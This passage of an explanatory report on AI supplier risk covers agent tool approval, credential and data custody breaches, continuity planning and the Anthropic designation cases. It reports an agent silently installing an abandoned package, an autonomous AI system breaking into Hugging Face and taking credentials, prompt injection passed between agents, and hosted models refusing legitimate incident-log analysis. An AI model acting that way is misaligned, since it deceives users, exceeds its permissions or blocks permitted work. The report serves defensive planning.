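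An approved list needs software to enforce it. In one session that Glow Labs studied, an agent looked up a package, learned that its owners had abandoned it, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Many agent programs can run a check before each action, and this check could block anything not on the list. Popularity is a poor basis for approval, since Kraishan found almost no link between a server's popularity and its security.

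Fixed versions and change reviews work best for servers on the organisation's own machines. OX Security found that 67% of MCP servers ran on their publisher's infrastructure, where customers can't verify the code. It found that 82% were malicious from the first version it observed, so there was no clean version to compare them with. Change reviews can also disrupt work. *ProbeID* (2026) found that blocking tools whose behaviour had changed cut corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%, but the agents completed fewer tasks. Reviewers need to see the exact text the model receives, because an approval screen may leave out invisible characters.

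Human approval works only if the reviewer has time to read each email. If the assistant sent 5,000 emails a day and each took a minute to check, the insurer would need about 83 hours of review a day. The insurer could instead require approval only for emails to addresses that aren't in the claim file. The mail service should enforce that rule, not the email tool. The rule would also catch a hidden copy like the one in postmark-mcp. Blocking unfamiliar websites would miss it because the copy was sent through Postmark itself.

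An agent with a web reader can leak data even without an email tool, by putting the data in the address of a page it requests, so the reader should open only approved sites. An email tool that can read the inbox as well as send messages is risky on its own, because anyone can email instructions to the agent.

The most reliable solution is to split the work between two agents, much as the May guidance recommends separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles. One agent reads the garage's website but has no access to claim files or email, while the other handles the claim and never sees the website. Mohiuddin's attacks show why the first agent mustn't send the second ordinary text. If the first agent can send only a price, as a number in a fixed field, it can't pass on hidden instructions, although a dishonest garage can still supply a false price.

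## Suppliers that hold data and credentials

Custody risk is the risk of harm when a supplier that holds an organisation's data, or keys to its systems, suffers a breach or misuses what it holds. Unlike the risk from a malicious model, package or tool, it does not require anything malicious to enter the organisation. After a custody breach, the organisation's own machines may be clean, in which case rebuilding them would achieve nothing.

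One attack can be both a package compromise and a custody risk. In March 2026, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI laboratories, installed a malicious version of the LiteLLM gateway. The package compromise at Mercor was a custody risk for the laboratories and experts whose information it held, even if they had never heard of LiteLLM.

A thief who steals documents from a supplier gets at most what the customer handed over, but the customer can never get the copies back. Stolen credentials can expose records that the supplier never stored, because they give the thief access to everything they unlock. The customer can cancel them if it discovers the theft in time.

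### Where a prompt can go

Suppose the insurer buys a document product with AI built in, and a claims handler asks it to summarise a medical report. The prompt contains the request, the report and often earlier messages that the product adds. Several outside parties may receive some or all of this material. For each one, the insurer needs to know the retention period (how long the party keeps a copy), whether the party trains models on the material, and which subcontractors receive it. The table shows typical arrangements, though contracts vary.

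| Party | What it receives | Retention | Training use | Subcontracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product vendor | The question, report, answer and user's identity | Often until the customer deletes the conversation or closes the account | May use conversations to improve its own features | Chooses the model supplier and often the cloud host |
| Model supplier | The full prompt, with the vendor's instructions added | From nothing to a fixed period for abuse checks, or longer if it stores files for the user | Depends on its contract with the vendor, which the insurer may never see | May rent servers and hire reviewers |
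| Cloud host | Whatever its customers store, usually encrypted | Until its customer deletes it, and longer in backups | Normally none | May use outside support staff |
| Logging and analytics firms | Error reports and usage records, sometimes with whole prompts | Their own schedule | May use the records to improve their own products | Usually have a cloud host of their own |
| Human reviewers | Conversations flagged for abuse or sampled for quality | Notes and ratings may outlast the conversation | Their ratings may become training data | Often work for an outside contractor |

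A supplier's promise about one of these columns gives little assurance about the others. A supplier that never trains on customers' data may still store it for months. Even if the model supplier keeps nothing, the product vendor may have the whole conversation in its history, and a logging firm may have received the medical report in an error report. Training use is the hardest to undo, for the same reason that poisoned training data is hard to undo.

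Users may not expect people to review their conversations with an AI. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies' staff review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has confirmed the allegation, but a buyer can ask any supplier who reads conversations, for what purpose and in which country.

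Retention has a measurable effect on the size of a breach. If an intruder copies everything in storage and then reads new requests as they arrive, the number of exposed requests is:

requests per day × (days retained + days the intruder stays)

If a supplier receives 5,000 requests a day and an intruder stays in its systems for a week, the intruder could read 185,000 requests with 30-day retention and 70,000 with seven-day retention. With no retention, the intruder could still read the 35,000 requests that arrive during that week. Shorter retention does not protect keys, because the supplier has to keep them for as long as the connection works.

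### The Salesloft Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection used an OAuth token, a string of characters that lets one program access another without a password. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it.

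The Record reports Mandiant's preliminary findings that an intruder had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub from March to June 2025, and later reached Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 8 and 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. The intruder's requests carried valid tokens and did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself.

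The intruder targeted more than 700 Drift customers, and nearly 40 companies have said publicly that the campaign involved them, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. The larger figure counts companies that were targeted, including at least one that lost no data.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company, published a detailed account of its own losses:

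- 12 August: the intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records.
- 17 August: the intruder copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes.
- 20 August: Salesloft cancelled the connections between Drift and Salesforce.
- 23 August: Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare.
- 2 September: Cloudflare told its affected customers.

The intruder copied the data too fast for anyone to interrupt, but had spent more than four days exploring the records first, so an alert on logins from unfamiliar addresses would have had time to work. Cloudflare's customers learned of the theft 16 days after it happened. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, although it never asks customers to put keys in support cases. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

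The early warnings were incomplete. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that on 20 August Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without indicating that anyone had already stolen tokens. On 26 August, Google was still relaying Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Two days later, Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, because the intruder had also read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A customer who followed only the first notice would have left its other tokens in place for eight days. A safer response to any such notice is to cancel every credential the supplier holds and narrow the scope afterwards.

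### Why one customer escaped

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, was also a target. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the stolen token failed because the company had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses.

Zscaler, another security company, lost customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. It had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but its token was still active. Its security chief told CyberScoop that the company had planned to retire the token by the end of August, after checking that nothing still used it. Trend Micro reports that SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, was also a victim, which suggests that its token also still worked after its contract ended. An organisation leaving a supplier should cancel the token on the day the service stops, since it can issue a new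 one if something breaks.

Address limits take work to set up. Okta's security chief described days or weeks of testing, and many suppliers don't offer the setting. The approved list also has to be narrow. Drift ran on Amazon's cloud, and the intruder first entered Cloudflare's records from an Amazon address, so a rule that allowed all of Amazon's addresses would have let the intruder in. Even a narrow list wouldn't help if the intruder sent requests from the supplier's own servers.

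A second method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a token to the program that requested it, so a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. Okta has an interest in recommending this method because it sells products that support it, but the reasoning is sound. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* argues that a program usually connects from a fairly fixed set of addresses, so restricting its keys should be easier than restricting a travelling employee's access.

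### The Mercor breach

Mercor's customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Several competing laboratories had therefore given the same contractor information about how they train their models.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says that the LiteLLM malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. PyPI removed the malicious versions on 24 March, but this did not end the access the intruder already had. Mercor emailed its experts about an incident in early April but did not send formal notices to those affected until 25 June, almost three months after the access ended. The notice also wrongly describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool.

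The size of the loss is uncertain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code, but it had a reason to exaggerate. Mercor (2026) says that the breach affected sensitive information on "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a class action covering more than 40,000 people. That is consistent with Mercor's statement, since 40,000 is under 1% of five million, but the lawsuit came before the investigation finished and doesn't establish how many people were affected.

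Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI kept its projects running and checked whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to Benzinga. OpenAI said that its users' data was unaffected. Anthropic also investigated. Meta later ended the relationship, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor said in a June statement that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's decision unless Mercor no longer counted Meta as a frontier laboratory.

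Mercor describes the effect on customers' information as very limited, because many customers have its experts work on the customer's own platform. This arrangement is worth copying because when a contractor's staff log in to the customer's system, the customer can restrict downloads, watch for unusual activity and close the accounts in minutes. The staff can still copy what they see on screen.

Custody risk also includes misuse of data by the supplier. By late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Some plaintiffs allege that the company monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients and used recorded interviews to train AI. Mercor disputes the claims. If they are true, much of the harm did not depend on a breach, and better security would not have prevented it.

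Customers shouldn't rely on the market to punish a careless supplier. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that by July Mercor was discussing a $20 billion valuation, twice that of the previous October.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, within days of detecting it, but did not yet know which model the system used. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

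The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. When it published the disclosure, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines, hired outside investigators and informed law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

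The insurer only downloads from Hugging Face, so its token should be read-only. If someone stole a token that allowed publishing, they could upload an altered model under the insurer's name, and the insurer would have to check everything in its account.

For its investigation, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the hosted models it tried first refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in those logs away from another supplier. Organisations that expect to use AI after an incident should choose and test a local model beforehand, because breach logs are among their most sensitive documents.

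### What a supplier assessment can establish

Before signing, a buyer usually asks for some combination of four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | What the supplier is prepared to state in writing on a given date | Whether the answers are true, complete or still current |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certifier found a working system for managing AI, with policies, responsibilities and risk reviews | Whether a particular model or product is secure |
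| SOC 2 report | An independent auditor examined the supplier's controls, on one date (Type 1) or over a period of months (Type 2) | Systems outside the audit, and anything that changed afterwards |
| Independent security test | Skilled testers tried to break in and reported what they found | Flaws they missed or had no permission to look for |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest to misread. It covers how a company manages its AI work, but a buyer may take the certificate as proof that the AI is safe. Even a careful company that holds the certificate can have a token stolen. A SOC 2 report gives buyers more to check because it describes the system, the auditor's tests and any failures. Some reports exclude the supplier's cloud host or other subcontractors. Buyers should also check that the report covers the product they are buying, particularly after a merger. Salesloft had acquired Drift the year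 before the theft, and the intruder explored both companies' systems.

There is only weak evidence that any of these predicts fewer breaches. Zscaler's security chief told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's questionnaire, and probably hundreds or thousands of others. A questionnaire can therefore miss a serious weakness, but one failure doesn't prove that questionnaires are useless, because nobody can count the breaches they prevented by steering buyers to other suppliers.

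A fair comparison would be difficult too. Certified suppliers are often larger and hold more data, so attackers have more reason to target them. If, for illustration, 5% of uncertified suppliers and 3% of certified ones had a breach each year, a study would need about 1,500 suppliers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. A company with 50 suppliers would expect 2.5 breaches a year if all the suppliers were uncertified and 1.5 if all were certified, and couldn't distinguish that difference from luck.

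Buyers learn more by asking suppliers a few questions about how a breach would unfold. How does the supplier store customers' tokens, and can it cancel them all within an hour? Can the customer restrict a token to certain IP addresses? Which staff and subcontractors can read prompts? Zscaler's security chief didn't know how Salesloft stored its tokens, even after the questionnaire. A buyer can check some answers directly, for example by creating a test token and trying to use it from an unapproved IP address.

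### Contract terms that change the outcome

A contract cannot stop an intruder. It can reduce what the supplier holds, speed up the customer's response and decide who pays.

The contract should let the supplier use customer data only to provide the service, and should exclude training unless the customer agrees to it separately. A vague right to "improve our services" may allow training, human review or both. The contract should also set a deadline for deleting the data, including backups, logs and subcontractors' copies, and require the supplier to confirm the deletion in writing. The supplier may need an exception for records that a court orders it to keep, and it should tell the customer what it has kept.

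The customer needs a current list of the supplier's subcontractors, notice before a new one receives data, and a right to leave without penalty if it objects. The supplier should also have to hold each subcontractor to the same data terms. Such a list would still have missed the cause of the Mercor breach, because it doesn't show what software the companies holding the data run. Mercor had installed a tool called LiteLLM, and a tool's publishers don't become subcontractors who handle customers' data when a supplier installs it.

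A deadline for incident notice works best when it is short, such as 24 hours, and starts when the supplier first suspects a breach rather than when it finishes investigating. The notice should state whether the intruder could have taken credentials, even if the answer is "unknown". In the Drift case, a 24-hour deadline starting from Salesloft's action on 20 August would have meant Cloudflare was warned two days earlier. People whose keys were in the stolen support cases could then have replaced those keys sooner, although the intruder had already copied the cases three days before Salesloft acted.

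Customers need notice of model changes because a change can affect who holds their data as well as the quality of the output. A vendor that switches to another model may start sending prompts to a new company in a new country, with a different retention period. The customer should have time to test the replacement and refuse the new data route. For urgent security fixes, the vendor should be able to make the change first and give notice afterwards.

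Audit rights are usually weaker than they sound. Few customers have the staff to inspect a large supplier's premises, and an inspection by one customer can threaten the confidentiality of others. A right to the full SOC 2 report, a summary of recent security tests and answers to follow-up questions is more useful than a right to inspect. After a breach, the customer should also have a right to the findings that concern its own data and to the logs of how its tokens were used.

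Liability clauses often limit what the supplier pays to one year's fees. Suppose an insurer pays a supplier $60,000 a year and a breach affects 40,000 claimants. Letters and credit monitoring at $10 per claimant would cost $400,000, and the supplier would pay at most 15% of that. A separate, higher limit for data breaches is worth more than a general promise to take security seriously. Even with a higher limit, the supplier pays only after the harm has occurred, and may pay nothing if it has gone bankrupt.

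When a customer leaves, the supplier should return the customer's data in a format that another supplier can use, continue the service for a period, and delete the data once the transfer has succeeded. The customer should cancel tokens from its own side of the connection, without waiting for the supplier.

### If the supplier won't negotiate

A small firm usually has to accept a large AI supplier's standard terms and is unlikely to win a higher liability limit, its own audit rights or a custom notice period. But bargaining power helps more with recovering money after an incident than with preventing one. Cloudflare and Zscaler are large companies with security specialists, and both lost data through Drift. Okta avoided losing data through a setting on its own Salesforce account.

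Organisations should first check the product tier, because it often determines which terms and settings apply. Business versions of AI products commonly exclude customer data from training by default and come with a data processing agreement, while consumer versions may offer neither protection. A firm of ten people can usually buy the business version, though some suppliers reserve zero data retention or a choice of storage region for larger contracts. Buyers should read the terms for the exact product, since a supplier may treat its chatbot and its programming interface differently. A business account also gives little protection if staff keep using personal ones.

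An administrator can then turn off training, sharing links, and feedback buttons that send conversations for review. They can also shorten the retention period and remove unused connections. Product updates can add features or change defaults, so someone should check these settings every few months. The administrator should save a copy of the terms and settings at each check, because a supplier can usually change its standard terms with little notice.

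Data minimisation means sending only what the task needs. It reduces the risk from every party in the chain and doesn't require anyone's agreement. The insurer could send two relevant pages of a medical report instead of twenty, replace the claimant's name with a code, and keep the list of codes on its own server. If only one request in five needs a medical report, the assistant shouldn't attach one to the other four. With 5,000 requests a day, each kept for seven days, that would cut the number of stored requests containing a report from 35,000 to 7,000.

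Replacing names with codes doesn't make a record anonymous, because a rare illness, a date and a small town may be enough to identify someone. Removing all three could make the summary useless. Instructions to staff are also unreliable, as the 104 tokens in Cloudflare's support cases show. A filter that checks prompts for passwords, keys and identity numbers before they leave the organisation will catch many that people miss, but it will do poorly with sensitive facts in ordinary prose. For documents where that remaining exposure is unacceptable, a small firm can avoid outside AI suppliers by running an open-weight model on its own machines or having a person do the work.

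## Losing access to a supplier

Continuity risk is the risk that an organisation loses a service it depends on, or that the service changes so much that it no longer meets the organisation's needs. It can arise even when the supplier acts within its contract.

The causes differ mainly in how much warning they give and how long the loss lasts.

| Cause | What happens | Typical warning | Typical length |
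|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | The supplier's systems or its cloud host fail | None | Minutes to hours |
| Model retirement | The supplier withdraws a version | Often months | Permanent |
| Silent change | The supplier alters the model behind an unchanged name | None | Until somebody notices |
| Supplier failure | The supplier runs out of money and closes or sells up | Weeks, sometimes less | Permanent, or a change of owner |
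| Supplier's restrictions | The contract or the model's training rules out a use | Contract terms are known in advance, but refusals often aren't | Until the customer switches |
| Government action | A government bars a supplier or restricts exports | Hours to months | Months or years |

During Hugging Face's July investigation, a supplier's restrictions stopped hosted models from reading logs that contained attack commands. In the Anthropic case, a supplier's restrictions led to government action.

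### The Anthropic designation

In March 2026 the US government designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk. Anthropic was the first American company to receive this designation, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*.

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the background. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

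On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use a law on products essential to national security to compel it to supply Claude. The deadline passed on 27 February. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

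Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. The department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Anthropic challenged each determination in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
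|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Purchases covered | Defence purchases for national security systems | Agencies' information technology, including work by subcontractors |
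| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won, 2–1, on 25 September |

Both statutes require a written finding that the action is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available.

### Sabotage and unreliability

The courts dealt with two meanings of "supply chain risk". One is that somebody secretly corrupts a product. The other, a form of continuity risk, is that a supplier openly limits its product, which may then fail to do what the customer needs.

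In the California case, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 covers only sabotage. The statute is aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access copies of Claude already running on national security systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that the department couldn't trust Anthropic.

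Lin didn't believe the fear was genuine. The official who wrote the risk assessment was also negotiating the contract, and the day after the designation became final he told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. She entered final judgment and vacated the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026), but the department remained free to stop buying Claude.

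In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that section 4713 also covers unreliability. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing military operation overseas. The department therefore couldn't be sure that Claude would work when needed. On the constitutional claim, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views.

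Much of the disagreement is about the phrase "otherwise manipulate". It follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so Anthropic argued that it also requires bad intent. The majority gave "manipulate" its neutral meaning of skilfully arranging or controlling something, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Training a model to refuse a task is manipulation under that reading, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, concluded from the surrounding words and the law's history that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, but its account of the dissent quotes the opinion directly.

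The majority's concern makes sense for a customer planning for continuity, because a supplier's good motives don't help an office that can't process claims. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes this argument for the government: a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

It is a weaker basis for a power to exclude companies, because it applies to almost every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, but that is true of every large model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company would count as a risk if it said it would cut off a customer that doesn't pay.

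The evidence about Claude was also weaker than the majority's summary suggests. Lin's order records that one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national security users. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the department's usage policy, which was purely contractual.

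The rulings conflict on why the government acted, but less on the statutes than their results suggest. Lin found retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit majority found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and its exclusion. The D.C. Circuit didn't dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

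On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former senior national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

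### What contractors have to do meanwhile

The government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep restrictions in place. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while the case was pending, so contractors have had no relief from it.

The reach of the exclusion is unclear. Steptoe noted on 19 October that the department still hadn't posted a formal exclusion order on SAM, the government's procurement website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. But it had told certain contractors directly to remove Anthropic's products. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement. That is sensible, but a contractor that has received no instruction should read its contract and ask its contracting officer before it removes a working system.

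Contracts that include the FASCSA clauses may require a company to find out where it uses Anthropic's products in government work, report that use and stop if told to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that this includes indirect use and can apply to companies outside the United States. A subcontractor in Frankfurt might therefore have to check whether its document software runs on Claude. A company may still be able to use Claude for its own payroll or marketing, depending on the case. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban on any business with Anthropic.

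### Dependence on foreign jurisdictions

European organisations worry that a US government decision could cut off American services they rely on. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

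The Anthropic designation is weaker evidence for this worry than it may seem. It restricted what the US government and its contractors could use, but an insurer in Frankfurt could still rent Claude for its own business. However, a designation can hurt a supplier's other customers by weakening the supplier. Anthropic told the California court that bringing the restrictions back would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and nobody contradicted it. A European supplier offers some protection, provided it neither runs its model on an American cloud nor resells an American model.

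China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for future open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

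An organisation that has already downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can therefore expect to keep using it. It is less certain to get the next version, which matters if it relies on the developer for improvements. The draft could also affect a Chinese supplier that wants to run a restricted model in a European data centre, where many European customers would prefer their data to be processed.

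War can cut off a region without any change in the law. In March 2026 Amazon reported that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Cloud companies usually spread a region's servers over several sites so that a fire or power cut at one doesn't stop the others, but those sites may all be within range of the same attack. The hypothetical insurer's Riyadh office would need a backup outside the Gulf, and would first have to check that it is allowed to send claimants' data there.

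### What happens to data when a supplier fails

Character.AI, which let people talk to AI characters, was once worth more than $1 billion. It announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

Character.AI's assets for sale included its users' conversations, which contained a great deal of personal information. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the objections. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said in its announcement of the auction that the service will keep running and that users' data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

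So a supplier can fail while its service keeps running, and a company that customers never chose may end up holding their data. Character.AI mostly served consumers, whereas a business customer would normally have a contract that limits the use of its data and requires deletion. Even then, a bankrupt supplier may have few staff left to delete the data. Customers should export what they need and delete the supplier's copies at the first serious sign of trouble, while the service still lets them.

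### Whether a second supplier is worth it

Suppose the insurer's claims assistant relies on a hosted model that is available 99.5% of the time. Adding a second supplier with the same record looks like an enormous improvement:

- One supplier: 0.5% of 8,760 hours, or about 44 hours of downtime a year
- Two independent suppliers: 0.5% × 0.5% of 8,760 hours, or about 13 minutes
- The same two suppliers behind one gateway that is available 99.9% of the time: about 9 hours

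The gateway causes nearly all of the 9 hours of downtime, because the assistant stops whenever the gateway does. Adding a third supplier would save at most 13 minutes a year. Letting the assistant contact one supplier directly when the gateway fails would help far more, cutting the total to about 16 minutes. The insurer would then have to protect a second copy of that supplier's key, stored outside the gateway.

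The 13-minute figure also holds only if the suppliers never fail for the same reason. If they rent servers from the same cloud company and that company causes a tenth of each one's downtime, they are down together for about 4.6 hours a year even with a perfect gateway. Buyers should ask where each supplier runs its models. The insurer loses another 3.3 hours a year if its main supplier has 20 short outages and switching suppliers takes ten minutes each time.

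With a second supplier, the insurer has more keys to protect, another contract, and another company that receives claimants' details. It also has to adapt its prompts to the second model and retest them whenever either supplier releases a new version. If each test takes five working days and each supplier releases two versions a year, the second supplier adds ten days of testing a year.

At 5,000 requests a day, reducing annual downtime from 44 hours to 9 prevents delays to about 7,250 requests. If staff spent five minutes handling each one by hand, they would need about 600 hours. The real saving is smaller, since many requests can wait an hour, but it probably still exceeds ten days of testing. A team that uses the assistant a few dozen times a day would do better to accept the outages.

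The case for spare capacity is stronger for long losses of access than for ordinary outages. An organisation that had to stop using its only supplier and took 180 days to replace it would lose as much service as in almost a century of ordinary outages at 44 hours a year. But spare capacity at a similar company may not help if both companies face the same risk. For example, using two American suppliers reduces the risk from bankruptcy or an outage much more than the risk from American policy.

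### Fixed versions and regression tests

Many suppliers offer fixed model versions, which are dated releases they promise not to change. Using one prevents most unannounced changes and gives the organisation time to test the next version before switching. The supplier may still retire the version or change the filters around the model. Customers who buy AI as part of another product often can't choose the version.

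Regression tests reveal changes that a fixed version doesn't prevent. The organisation keeps a set of requests with agreed acceptable answers, and runs it before every planned change and on a schedule, such as once a week. The insurer's set should cover each language it works in. It should also include claims with graphic injury reports or suspected fraud, because a model that has become more cautious is most likely to refuse these.

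Small changes are hard to detect. Suppose the assistant normally gets 10 of 200 test cases wrong. That number could vary by chance between about 4 and 16 from run to run, so a rise to 20 would deserve investigation, but a rise to 14 might just be chance. Larger test sets help, though somebody has to write the answers and keep them current. A test set also covers only the problems that the people who wrote it thought of.

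### An open-weight fallback and a manual procedure

An open-weight model downloaded to the organisation's own machines is the best protection against a hosted supplier that closes, changes its terms or comes into conflict with a government. The model needs the usual security checks and enough hardware to handle the work, and that hardware may sit idle most of the year. The model will probably perform worse than the hosted one, so in an emergency the insurer could use it only for summaries and search, and leave settlement recommendations to staff.

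Governments can restrict the fallback too. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. It published the order only in October, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology, and contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses must report any they find within three business days. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes separate orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence, which define their coverage differently.

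Private companies may still use DeepSeek for their own business, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). But a company that switched from Claude to a DeepSeek model for its federal work would still be using an excluded supplier.

If every model is unavailable, people have to do the work. At five minutes each, 5,000 requests a day would take about 417 hours, or 52 full-time staff, whom the insurer probably no longer employs. A manual procedure therefore has to identify the work that can't wait. If a tenth of the requests are urgent, six people could handle them. Those people need access to the claim files without the assistant, written instructions, and enough practice to remember how to do the job. The procedure costs little and doesn't depend on any AI supplier, but staff can't use it to handle all the requests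 for long.

### Rehearsing an exit

An exit plan combines these measures into a tested way to leave a supplier without stopping the service. It should name the person who can order the switch. It also needs a list of every system that uses the supplier, including other vendors' products that run on the same model, and a current export of the organisation's prompts, test sets, settings and data. The last steps are cancelling the supplier's access and enforcing the deletion and transition terms in the contract.

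Some of this is guesswork until tested, so the insurer could block its main model for one morning a year, starting with one city, and run the claims assistant on the fallback. Such rehearsals tend to reveal problems like a forgotten script with the old supplier's name written into it, or a replacement whose usage limit is too low for a full day's traffic. The rehearsal should also include an hour with the gateway switched off.

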